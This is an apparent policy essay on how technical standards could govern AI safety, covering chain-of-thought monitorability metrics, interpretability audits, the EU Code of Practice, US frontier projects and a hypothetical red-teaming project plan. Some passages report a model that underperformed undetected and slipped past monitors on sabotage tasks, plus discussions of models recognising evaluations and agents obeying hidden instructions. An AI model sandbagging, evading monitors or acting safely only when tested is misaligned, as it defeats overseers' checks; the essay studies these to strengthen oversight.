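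Researchers have not settled on what to measure. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, have a language model grade whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) instead measures how often a monitor notices that a change to the input, such as a planted hint, caused the answer. If a model solves 80% of problems with the hint and 20% without it, the hint accounts for three-quarters of its successes. A monitor that flags 60% of those successes then scores 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8.

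The two measures can disagree completely. If a model copies its answer from the hint and then writes a flawless proof, it gets full marks from Emmons and colleagues' grader, but its reasoning contains nothing for the monitor to flag. The hint-based score is also flawed, because a monitor that flagged every answer would score a perfect 1.

Monitorability itself may also be disappearing. Korbak and colleagues (2025) warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that it may be fragile. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When instructed to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. These results come mostly from tests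 that told the model to evade, and OpenAI found no sign of hidden codes in the text. But OpenAI described a "substantial decrease" in the system card, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* that Astra also uses a design in which part of the network processes its own output several times before the model writes anything. The more reasoning a model does this way, the less of it appears in the model's written output. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that monitoring could get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. OpenAI researchers said they had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the effects of advanced AI, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide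 standard with "thoughtful technical specifications".

A pass mark would probably do harm here, because developers would have a reason to train a model's reasoning until it scored well. The Frontier Model Forum advises against training reasoning to "look nice" because the text could then become a less accurate account of what the model does. It doesn't recommend publishing the reasoning either, because that could create the same pressure. Requiring developers to report the score and the method, alongside the previous model's score, would create less of that pressure and would have shown the drop from Sol to Astra.

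### Alignment training

Since ISO and the IEC prefer performance requirements, a standard would more likely call for evidence of what the training achieved. OpenAI, for example, tested Astra on more than 54,000 simulated internal coding tasks and reported roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as for Sol.

The number of flags depends on the monitor as well as the model. Suppose the older model misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitor caught 80 of them, while the newer one misbehaved in 80 but hid it better, so the monitor caught 40. Flags would have halved while misbehaviour fell by only a fifth. OpenAI's internal monitoring covers actions as well as reasoning, which limits this effect, and Astra may well be better aligned. A clause that required the flag count would still have to require the monitor's detection rate on both models, measured with planted misbehaviour.

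### Forms open to an immature method

| Form | What the text could contain | What the committee needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | An entry for "activation probe" | Agreement on what the term covers |
| Technical report | A survey of methods, with their detection rates and known failures | Several published studies |
| Informative annex | A worked example of an audit that uses a model's internals | One good public example |
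| Duty to report | Whether the provider used such a method, how, and what it found | Questions whose answers an assessor can check |
| Test with a pass mark | A minimum detection rate, or a limit on what the test finds | A defined quantity, a ground truth and agreement between laboratories |

Interpretability could take any of the first four forms today. By the questions for sorting research results, it is still guidance at best as a measurement, but a duty to report concerns what the provider did, which an assessor can check in its records. Such a clause might read:

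"The provider shall state whether it examined the model's activations before release. If it did, it shall report the method, the question it investigated, the method's detection and false-alarm rates on models with planted behaviours, and the result of a simpler method on the same question."

A provider could comply by answering "no", and the buyer would at least know that. Each item in the second sentence addresses a weakness in the published research. The simpler method is included because Kantamneni and colleagues found that it often does as well, and the false-alarm rate is included because AuditBench doesn't provide one. Researchers could also put these details into a profile for NIST's documentation template without waiting for a new ISO project.

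The closest thing to a workable pass mark would be one for auditors. A standard could require an audit team to find the planted behaviour in 12 of 20 test models, and wrongly flag no more than two of 20 clean ones, before its report on a real product was accepted. The best tool in AuditBench, which has a detection rate of 58%, would meet the first requirement only about half the time. The organiser would also need to keep building new test models, because Sheshadri and colleagues have published theirs and auditors could practise on them.

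### Whether to enter early

Shared terms are the easiest benefit to get. In TS 6254, ISO/IEC themselves complain of inconsistent terminology, and *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) still lists competing definitions. "Feature" is especially easy to misread. In the March 2025 draft it means a measurable property of an object or event, such as an applicant's income, while in research on sparse autoencoders it means a pattern in the model's activations. If a clause required "the features that drive the decision", a provider could conform by listing its input columns.

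Early entry could also produce data that researchers can't collect themselves. Most published results come from open models or from a developer's own account of its products. If 30 providers reported detection rates in the same format for three years, a committee could see which methods keep working as models change. Developers may also fund more of the research, since they are readier to pay for work that customers ask about. Speed matters most for methods that rely on models' written reasoning. A project that began in early 2027 and took ISO's usual 18 to 36 months would finish between mid-2028 and early 2030, and by then some models may write down too little of their reasoning for anyone to establish a baseline.

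However, a weak check gains authority once it appears in a standard. A buyer who sees "interpretability audit: no findings" may not know that the method misses most hidden behaviours. Explanations are also persuasive in themselves. Gerasimov and colleagues note that automatic tools can produce plausible descriptions even for the features of random networks. The March 2025 draft of TS 6254 has an annex with headings on over-interpretation and "excessive persuasion".

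A weak check can also displace a better one, and AuditBench provides direct evidence of this. When the agent was given a tool that pushed the model's activations towards honesty, its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. The agent had a fixed budget for each investigation, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents can struggle to separate a tool's signal from its noise. A standard that required auditors to use that tool would have made these audits worse.

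Supporters of early entry can reply that nothing they propose is permanent. TS 6254, for example, is due for review by September 2028. The evidence on sparse autoencoders changed considerably in the 17 months between Paulo and Belrose's paper and the one by Gerasimov and colleagues, and reviewers can take that into account. ISO has begun to replace ISO/PAS 8800 less than two years after publishing it.

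The reply works for definitions, reports, annexes and reporting duties, which are easy to withdraw, but it is much weaker for a pass mark. By the time of the review, companies will have bought the tools and consultants will be selling the audits, and these two groups fill the committees. Even if the committee withdraws the test, contracts that cite the old edition by date will keep it in use. A committee could make withdrawal easier by stating at the outset what would trigger it, for example if by 2028 tools that use a model's internals still find fewer planted behaviours than questioning alone.

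## Do the standards reach the most capable general-purpose models?

Formal standards hardly cover the most capable general-purpose models, though developers test models such as Claude and GPT-6 Astra for sabotage and hidden reasoning. The European standards that JTC 21 is drafting don't apply to them directly. Europe relies on a code of practice instead, and in the United States a committee has only recently started work on a consensus standard.

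### What the Commission requested

The European Commission's request to JTC 21 covers Articles 9 to 15, 17 and 43 of the AI Act, which set the duties for high-risk systems and the procedures for checking them. It leaves out Chapter V, which sets the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models. The strictest of these duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* estimates that 5 to 15 companies worldwide develop such models.

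The standards can still affect these models indirectly. If a company builds a recruitment tool on a large language model, the tool is a high-risk system, so its provider has to manage its risks and test it. But that work would not normally include checking whether the underlying model can help someone make a nerve agent, because that risk is unrelated to recruitment.

### How the Code of Practice was written

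The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, years before a committee could have finished a standard. The Commission appointed independent experts to chair the drafting of a voluntary code to fill the gap. Work began in October 2024, and the chairs published three drafts before the final version of 10 July 2025. They collected comments through an EU survey, working group meetings and separate workshops for model providers, according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission counted more than 1,000 contributors.

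The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta isn't on the list. Companies that don't sign have to show by other means that they comply with the AI Act.

The safety chapter specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reports considerable tension in the negotiations over whether to focus on such extreme dangers or give fundamental rights equal weight. It calls the result a compromise, but the four risks hardly touch on fundamental rights. After nine months of drafting, the chapter brought loss of control, a term SC 42's vocabulary doesn't define, into European compliance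 work.

| | Safety chapter of the Code | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting time | About nine months | About three years |
| Drafters | Chairs and vice-chairs appointed by the Commission | Experts appointed by national standards bodies |
| Access to drafts | Three drafts, free to everyone | Committee members, then the public during the enquiry |
| Objections | The chairs decided what to change | The committee had to seek consensus, and countries voted |
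| Legal effect | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance | Presumption of conformity |

The European Commission describes the presumption of conformity as unique to harmonised standards. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* states that signatories who follow the Code also get the presumption, but the Commission's account is safer to rely on.

A safety researcher could read and comment on the Code much more easily than a JTC 21 draft, because she didn't have to go through a national body, pay a fee or have a password. But she had no right to have a sustained objection resolved, model providers had their own workshops, and the chairs alone decided the final wording.

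### How the safety chapter uses research

The safety chapter refers to research without prescribing particular tests. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" Safety and Security Framework, a document that describes how they keep systemic risks acceptable. The chapter also expects state-of-the-art evaluations, such as benchmarks, red-teaming, human-uplift trials and "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, like those in AuditBench.

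"State of the art" means almost opposite things in the Code and in the Commission's request to JTC 21. In the request, as in the draft risk management standard, it means consolidated findings and need not include experimental research. In the Code's glossary, it means the forefront of research, beyond best practice. The Code could therefore expect a developer to consider a new sabotage evaluation that is still too immature for a harmonised standard.

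This keeps the Code current but makes compliance hard to check. Suppose a developer runs an uplift trial with 30 people in each group and finds no effect. The developer could argue that few companies run such trials. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could reply that the trial was too small to detect a serious effect. The Code doesn't specify a sample size that would settle the argument. Signatories also set their own criteria for acceptable risk, as providers do under the draft risk management standard.

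Some commitments that don't depend on new science also need explaining. In October 2026 the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret Commitment 8, which requires providers to allocate four kinds of responsibility: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The report draws on legal analysis and on practice in other safety-critical industries. It includes a detailed checklist, close to what a standards committee would write, and was published more than 15 months after the Code.

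### Whether Europe plans a standard for these models

Under Article 40 of the AI Act, the Commission can request standards on the duties for general-purpose models "as applicable", but it doesn't appear to have done so. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that the Commission had chosen to test the Code of Practice first, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. The Future of Life Institute had expected standards in August 2027 at the earliest.

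The later date is more plausible. If the Commission began preparing a request in January 2027, a standard would be cited in early 2033 if the process took the average of 6.1 years. Even meeting the Commission's proposed target of four years would mean early 2031. JTC 21 can't easily start on its own, because projects outside the Commission's existing request are paused.

Waiting to write a standard is defensible, since the AI Office will learn which commitments companies can meet and which evaluations are informative. A standard based on the models of 2025 might also have been obsolete on publication. But the Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, and can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces,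 because providers partly decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. Shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its safety work matches the Code, according to Daws (2026) in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*.

Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such decisions visible without dictating them. This would suit a standard well, because a committee could require every developer to record when it stopped testing, who decided and what the latest results were, without having to know the right moment to stop. An assessor could check the record, and after a few years researchers could compare the decisions.

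### A US consensus project on frontier AI

The nearest thing to a consensus standard for the most capable models is INCITS 594202x, a project on managing the "unique risks" of frontier AI. In June 2026, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited industry, government, academics and civil society to join. The project covers the whole risk management process and addresses threats from cyberattacks and biological weapons.

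INCITS will also take NIST's documentation draft to SC 42, so the INCITS frontier standard could become international by the same route. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the leading developers, supports the project, and its director moderated a session on the subject at ANSI's July summit. The Forum's support should bring in people who know how developers test these models, but it also means that companies subject to the standard may dominate the drafting. A safety researcher in the United States would probably have more influence on this project than anywhere else in formal standardisation, because it has barely begun.

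Auditors have nothing from the committee to apply until it finishes. If the project took ISO's usual 18 to 36 months from June 2026, the standard would appear between December 2027 and June 2029, though a national project need not follow that timetable.

### CAISI's work on agents

CAISI (now CAISSI) has concentrated on AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks. Early in 2026 it asked the public for information on agent security, and the Frontier Model Forum responded on 9 March. In February NIST also announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative to encourage industry-led standards and open protocols and to support research on agent security and identity.

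Agent identity is a good subject for a standard because people can specify it exactly. When an agent books a trip for an employee, for example, a standard could require the airline's system to receive a verifiable record of which agent is acting, for whom and with what spending limit. Two assessors could check that record and agree. It is harder to determine whether the agent would exceed its limit if a hidden instruction told it to, and researchers don't yet have a test for this that covers future attacks.

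Companies that sell agents in Europe also face overlapping security documents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) compares ISO/IEC 27090, the draft European standard prEN 18282 and ETSI's baseline, prEN 304 223. Different committees are writing them on different timetables, and each has a different legal effect. A provider that follows the ISO/IEC and JTC 21 documents has to work out how their requirements correspond, with no authority to confirm the answer. Producing a tested mapping between the three would be a modest research project, and companies could use the result immediately.

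### The safety institutes' joint tests

The government institutes in the international network have also run tests together. NIST reported in November 2024 that the American, British and Singaporean institutes had led a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The pilot covered academic knowledge, performance in several languages and "closed-domain" hallucinations, which are false claims about material the model has been given. In 2025 the network tested agents for cyber capabilities, fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

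Joint tests are most useful to a committee for measuring reproducibility. Suppose five institutes each run the same 500 agent tasks and the model's true success rate is 50%. If only chance affected the results, each institute's rate would usually fall between about 46% and 54%. If they reported rates from 40% to 60%, most of the extra spread would come from differences in how they set up and scored the test. Whether a model met a 50% limit could then depend on which institute tested it, so the committee should settle the procedure before discussing a limit.

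The joint tests have no pass marks, so an auditor can't use them to approve a model. The institutes could agree on limits. Fort's 2024 paper on safety institutes lists safety thresholds for frontier models as a suitable subject for the countries that signed the Seoul Declaration. She rates that group high on expertise and speed of response but low on legitimacy. A broad membership like SC 42's would have more legitimacy but respond more slowly.

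There is also a commercial case for shared methods. Developers have to prepare model reports for the EU, and *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) argues that they should be able to reuse the evidence for regulators elsewhere. This would require evaluators in one country to produce results that a regulator in another can interpret. Christoph also notes that countries trying to build their own AI industries may prefer domestic tests even if they cost more.

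### Developers' frameworks and safety cases

After the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. Many contain capability thresholds. For example, a company might commit to stronger security if a model can give novices substantial help with a biological weapon. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a comparison by a group that included people from MLCommons, the AI Standards Lab and Canada's standards council, found that the frameworks and international risk management standards could reinforce each other. The frameworks contribute specific triggers for evaluation, which general risk management standards lack.

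An auditor can easily check whether a company did what its framework promised, but this test favours companies that promise little. If one developer commits to five evaluations and runs all five, while another commits to twenty and runs nineteen, the first passes and the second fails, although the second ran far more evaluations.

Outside criteria would avoid that problem. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria for identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk. The criteria adapt principles from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. An auditor could already use the list, but one research team chose the criteria and their weights, so a company that scored badly could reasonably object that it had no say. A consensus process would give companies a say, but it would take longer and might lose the stricter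 criteria.

Developers have also discussed safety cases, as OpenAI did in a September 2026 statement. Such a structured argument lets a developer choose its tests but makes it defend the choice. For frontier models, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish several kinds of argument. The developer may argue that:

- the model is unable to cause a catastrophe
- outside controls would stop it
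- the model is trustworthy even though it could cause one
- credible AI advisers judge it to be safe

Arguments from inability, controls and trustworthiness rest on very different evidence. If a model cannot complete any dangerous-capability test after serious elicitation, the developer can argue from inability, and an assessor can examine the tests. Once a model can complete those tests, the developer has to rely on controls, which depends on red-teaming of monitors and filters, or on trustworthiness, which depends on propensity tests and interpretability. Neither propensity tests nor interpretability yet supports a defensible pass mark.

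The consensus standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 already sets minimum requirements for the structure and contents of such an argument, called an assurance case, for any kind of system. An auditor could use it to find unstated assumptions or claims without evidence, but it doesn't specify how much evidence would show that a model won't sabotage its developer's code. UL 4600 gives car companies a list of topics their argument must cover. A similar list for frontier models would be a realistic goal for a committee, because it could require developers to address evaluation awareness without prescribing one test for it.

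### Audits by law and by agreement

Three US states had enacted laws on frontier safety frameworks by August 2026, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). California's SB 53 of 2025 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and explain how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into it. A finished INCITS standard would fall directly under that provision, though a developer could explain that it had adopted only part of the standard.

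Illinois's SB 315 brings outside audits into frontier AI law. The easiest audit under a framework law compares the developer's conduct with its own framework, which has the weakness described above. Two Californian bills from 2025 focus more on the auditors. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained a defence in some lawsuits. Each organisation would have proposed its own approach to assessing risk. Without shared criteria, developers would have had a reason to pick the most lenient certifier, and the attorney general would have had to spot the lenient ones when approving them. AB 1405 would set up a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct. A register helps to exclude dishonest auditors, but two honest ones could still reach opposite verdicts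 on the same model.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also relies on auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and unenforceable in court. No consensus standard for frontier models existed when the companies signed, so any criteria would have to come from the companies, the auditors or the government. Financial auditors' opinions on two companies are comparable because both companies follow the same accounting rules. Without shared rules, an AI auditor could confirm that each of the six had working controls and still be unable to tell a buyer which company's models were safer.

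Federal legislation could settle the criteria. OpenAI published its own blueprint on 2 June 2026, a day after a White House executive order on advanced AI and alongside a bipartisan draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). ARI claims that the Trump administration is regularly preventing the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". If ARI is right, developers can't prepare for the most consequential check on their models, and outside researchers can't find the flaws in that check.

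## When should a safety research project aim at a standard, and how should it be designed?

Auditors of frontier models have no shared criteria. Writing some is a good use of a safety researcher's time only if the results enter a standard, companies adopt the standard, they change their behaviour, and harm falls because of that change.

### The case for standards as a route to impact

*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019), a report for the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, argues that because standards bodies defer to technical expertise, one researcher can have unusual influence there. Trade rules, government purchasing and multinational companies can then spread the resulting standard around the world. A multinational that has to comply in one large market may find it cheaper to comply everywhere, and may then lobby other governments to impose the same rule on its local competitors.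 For example, DuPont pushed for a global ban on ozone-depleting chemicals after the United States regulated them.

A few years later, O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung applied the idea to AI powerful enough to transform society, in their Effective Altruism Forum post *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety*. They describe a common path in the United States, in which safety experts in industry converge on good practices, private standards bodies turn some of those into standards, and lawmakers then write a law that refers to them. If nobody has written up a good safety practice before lawmakers write the law, they will probably overlook it. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung therefore want safety researchers to join standards bodies early, and perhaps to found one devoted to advanced AI.

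They also list the costs, including capture by industry, slow procedures and weak democratic accountability. They add in a footnote that safety researchers' time is very valuable and they shouldn't move it to committee work lightly.

### From a result to an adopted standard

Cihon's 2019 advice suggests how hard it is to choose which standard to target. He thought SC 42's report on the robustness of neural networks was probably the most valuable place for researchers to engage. The standard that followed covers formal methods, which don't scale to large language models, so researchers who took his advice may have improved documents that barely apply to the systems they now worry about. He also expected them to learn how committees work, and that knowledge would still be useful.

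A committee may also write a reasonable clause without any particular researcher, so her contribution is only the difference her help makes to that clause. According to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026), Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, the specification on testing chatbots, and more than 250 experts from over 35 national bodies attended the SC 42 meeting that considered it in April 2026.

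Cihon distinguishes "network" standards, which companies adopt without pressure, from "enforced" ones, which they must be rewarded or compelled to adopt. Wi-Fi is a network standard because every equipment maker gains by using the same protocol as the others. A pollution standard needs outside pressure because it costs the factory money while the benefit goes to its neighbours. Safety tests mostly resemble the pollution standard. Such standards can still spread, as ISO 14001 for environmental management has. In 2017 companies held over 360,000 ISO 14001 certificates in 171 countries, although certification can cost upwards of $100,000 per site. For high-risk AI in Europe, the pressure comes from the law.

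The pressure to adopt standards weakens further from the point of sale. The World Trade Organization's agreement covers products and the processes behind them, but not basic research, and customers rarely ask how a laboratory ran its experiments. Cihon concluded that a safety standard for basic research was unlikely to develop without a concerted effort by AI researchers. Little of this pressure would therefore apply to a standard for preventing a model from sabotaging its developer's experiments before it is sold.

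### Do standards change practice or only paperwork?

Workplace safety provides the best evidence, because companies have to record injuries. OHSAS 18001, since replaced by ISO 45001, required companies to have safety procedures but did not set a maximum number of accidents. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US injury data, and estimated that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20% and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%.

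Safer workplaces were more likely to seek a certificate, so Viswanathan and colleagues matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how their injury numbers changed over time. Suppose an ordinary factory has 50 injuries a year, while the factories that choose certification had 40 before it and 32 afterwards. A buyer who compares certified factories with ordinary ones sees a 36% difference, but certification accounts only for the fall from 40 to 32, which is 20%. Matching can't fully rule out that some managers began a wider safety campaign in the year they sought the certificate, and that the campaign reduced injuries.

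*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) found that safety also improved after certification at 211 US-listed manufacturers. The gains were larger in companies with complex operations whose steps depend closely on one another. Among six Iranian companies, however, only one of the three certified companies improved, and certification had no clear effect on injuries overall, though a sample that small could easily miss a 20% reduction.

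The evidence on ISO 14001 is weaker. Much of it comes from surveys of managers, who have a reason to speak well of a certificate they paid for. Critics describe "symbolic" adoption, in which a company gains the reputation but changes its operations little. Cihon points out that the standard hasn't solved larger environmental problems, and expects AI standards to be a partial solution too.

Requirements about procedures may reduce a harm by about a fifth where somebody counts it every year, so it's wrong to dismiss them as paperwork. No comparable evidence exists for rare disasters, because there are too few to measure a reduction. Researchers working on a frequent harm, such as software that wrongly rejects job applicants, therefore have better grounds for optimism than those working on loss of control.

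Technical tests can fail when the system being tested recognises them. One commenter on the forum post asked what the Volkswagen emissions scandal would look like for advanced AI. Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official test and cut emissions only during testing. Similarly, a model that recognises an evaluation could behave safely only while being evaluated, even if nobody at the company intended it. Every provider could then pass without customers being any safer.

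### Going straight to developers or regulators

Another commenter doubted that standards could regulate very powerful AI. They argued that a company would have to go beyond any standard to be safe, so compliance would only distract it, and that standards could slow the most careful companies while a careless one won the race. Others replied that the leading companies will be under public scrutiny and that shared standards could become a basis for international monitoring. The objection about slowing careful companies is strongest when a standard is voluntary and expensive to follow. A law that covers every seller in a market also imposes the cost on careless companies, but it doesn't apply to companies that stay out of that market.

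In a reply to *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety*, Cihon argues that standards usually spread good practice from the leading companies to the rest, so they raise the minimum but seldom influence the leaders. This is a practical difficulty for alignment research, which mostly concerns the leaders' models.

Suppose, for illustration, that a test has a 30% chance of entering a standard, half of the market adopts the standard, half of the adopters change what they do, and harm from their products then falls by 20%. The expected reduction in harm across the market is 1.5%. If the standard takes four years, the average reduction over the first six years is only 0.5%.

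Now suppose the researcher offers the test to one developer with 20% of the market. The developer has a 40% chance of accepting it, and if it does, its products cause 20% less harm, starting after six months. The expected reduction in harm over the same six years is about 1.5%, three times as much as with the standard. If the developer has only 2% of the market, the reduction is 0.15%, less than a third of what the standard achieves.

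A standard therefore makes more sense when the market has many companies, because a researcher can't talk to all of them. Recruitment software, for example, has too many sellers to contact individually. A researcher with a new sabotage evaluation can talk to most of the 5 to 15 companies that develop the largest models, and should probably do that before aiming at a standard.

Working with a regulator can be both fast and far-reaching. If the staff of the EU's AI Office adopt a method, every developer they supervise has to deal with it, without a committee vote. But a regulator can drop a method as easily as it adopted it, and priorities can change quickly, as the safety institutes' change of emphasis in 2025 shows.

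A researcher can also develop a standard outside the committees and transfer it later, as Cihon recommends for some standards. Bell Laboratories' C programming language and Adobe's PDF format both eventually reached ISO after starting outside it. JTC 1 has a procedure for such transfers, in which approved organisations submit a finished specification directly to a vote of national bodies. More than a hundred standards had passed that way by 2019. If three developers already used a test, the committee would also have evidence that companies can run it.

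### What the cryptography competitions got right

NIST has run competitions for encryption methods in which the research aimed at a standard from the start. It announced the search for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in January 1997, when the existing US standard cipher had keys short enough for a well-funded attacker to guess. NIST accepted 15 candidates in 1998 and invited anyone to attack them. It cut the field to five in 1999, chose a design by the Belgian researchers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen in October 2000, and published the standard in November 2001.

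The competition for ciphers that could withstand quantum computers took longer. NIST announced it in 2016, admitted 69 candidates to the first round, and published the first three standards in August 2024.

These competitions worked because the participants agreed on what "broken" meant. Roughly, a cipher is broken if someone can defeat it with less work than trying every key. Trying every key for AES with 128-bit keys takes 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. All attackers can measure the work an attack takes in the same unit, and other experts can check the claim. This also lets them tell serious breaks from trivial ones. In 2011 researchers published an attack on AES that needs about a quarter of the full work. Strictly speaking, that is a break, but a quarter of 2¹²⁸ attempts is still infeasible, so people kept using AES.

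Two candidates in NIST's post-quantum cryptography competition failed so clearly that NIST didn't have to weigh anyone's opinion of either design. In 2022, Ward Beullens showed that he could recover a key of Rainbow, one of the finalists, in a weekend on a laptop. A few months later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke another candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on a single processor core. Each break was also a publishable paper, so rival researchers had a career reason to test the designs, which standards work rarely gives them.

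Surviving attack does not prove that a scheme is secure. The idea behind SIKE, for example, lasted eleven years before anyone broke it. AES was also easier to get adopted than a safety test would be, because both ends of an encrypted connection need the same cipher. This makes AES a network standard in Cihon's sense.

AI safety has no equivalent of trying every key, and people have to judge whether an answer gives usable help with a weapon. But a competition between tests might be possible if the organiser defined when a test is broken. For example, a test for hidden behaviour could count as broken if a team with a stated computing budget trains a model that passes the test but still shows the behaviour in at least 5% of the situations that should trigger it. Teams would submit tests and try to break each other's, and anyone could check a claimed break by running the model. A test that survived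 three years of this would still be unproven, but a committee would have much better reason to trust it than a test supported by a single paper.

### How a project for a standard differs from a paper

| | Ordinary paper | Project aimed at a standard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A gap in the literature | A gap in a draft with a known comment date |
| Terms | Whatever the field currently uses | The definitions the committee has adopted, with any departure explained |
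| Protocol | Often spread between an appendix and the code | Published before the experiment, in enough detail for a stranger to follow |
| Data | Shared if convenient | Shared under a licence that allows commercial reuse |
| Laboratories | One | Several, including some with no tie to the inventors |
| Main result | An average score | The score and its spread within and between laboratories |
| Output | A paper | A paper, draft clause text and a completed comment form |
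| Afterwards | The next paper | Years of answering questions and updating the tasks |

A team should plan its project from the comment deadline and start experiments before the comment period opens, because experiments take longer than comment periods. NIST allowed 60 days for comments on AI 800-2, its draft on benchmarks, and another 60 for its TEVV-Athlon framework, for which comments closed on 6 October 2026. A draft can also appear open to comment after the deadline has passed. The European enquiry on CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, a quality model for AI systems, closed in March 2026, although the catalogue gives July 2027 as the publication date.

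A revision is often a better opening. ISO/IEC published TS 25058, guidance on evaluating AI systems, in January 2024 (ISO/IEC, 2024), and by July 2025 the catalogue listed it for revision. Once a document is listed for revision, a committee has accepted that the text needs to change but may not have replacement wording yet.

Measuring how much laboratories differ requires separating out the variation due to chance. Suppose eight laboratories each make 400 jailbreak attempts on the same system, and the average success rate is 5%. Chance alone would give their results a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points. If the actual standard deviation is 3 points, most of the variation comes from differences between the laboratories, which have a standard deviation of √(3² − 1.1²) ≈ 2.8 points. A laboratory could then report anything from about 0% to 11% for this system, and whether the system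 met a pass mark of 4% would depend largely on which laboratory tested it.

With eight laboratories, a measured spread of 3 points is compatible with a true spread between about 2 and 6. Adding laboratories narrows this range more than testing more systems does, because a team of skilled attackers will probably get higher rates on every system.

The team should also find out where the spread comes from. If all eight laboratories score a shared set of 300 answers as well as their own, the team can see whether the laboratories score differently or find different attacks. A better scoring guide might fix disagreement about scoring, but not differences in attacking skill.

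Cihon's reply to the forum post suggests that participants publish what they submit to committees. Researchers could then measure whether such work has any effect, which nobody outside the European committees can do now. The team should publish its own submissions as far as confidentiality rules allow.

### An example on a calendar

A hypothetical project tests whether laboratories reach the same verdict on a chatbot when each generates its own jailbreaks from one written procedure. A committee would need to know this before it could replace a fixed list of attacks with such a procedure. The project targets ISO/IEC 42119-8 because its scope includes red-teaming and the interpretation of results. One partner laboratory already belongs to a national mirror committee, so the team can read drafts from the start.

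| Dates | Work | Person-months | Stop or change course if |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2027 | Read the current draft, write and publish the procedure in its terms, recruit eight laboratories | 5 | The drafters don't want an attack procedure |
| April to July 2027 | Two laboratories test three systems, revise the procedure once and repeat | 9 | Their success rates still differ by more than a factor of three on any system |
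| August 2027 to January 2028 | Eight laboratories test eight systems | 24 | Fewer than six laboratories finish |
| February to April 2028 | Publish the data and send clause text through three national bodies | 5 | The laboratories disagree on the verdict for more than one system, in which case the text becomes guidance |
| May 2028 to December 2031 | Answer comments, update the procedure, repeat a smaller test each year, take part in the review | 22 | Nobody uses the procedure by the end of 2029 |

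The project takes 65 person-months in total, a third of them after the results are out. If the pilot fails, the team will have used 14 person-months, about a fifth of the budget. It can still publish a paper and tell the committee that a standard should require providers to report red-teaming results but should not set a limit. If the drafters turn the procedure down in March 2027, the team can offer it to NIST for the catalogue of methods in NIST's testing draft.

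The committee could publish Part 8 at any time from March 2027 to September 2028. If it asks for comments in autumn 2027, the team will have only pilot results and should offer its text as a recommendation. If the committee publishes before the main study ends, the team's next chance to contribute is the specification's three-year review. A specification published in September 2028 would be reviewed in September 2031, so the plan runs to the end of that year.

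Few research grants last five years, so before the main study begins in August 2027, the team should have a written agreement that a body with steadier funding, such as MLCommons or a government safety institute, will take over the maintenance. If it doesn't have one by then, it should stop after the pilot.

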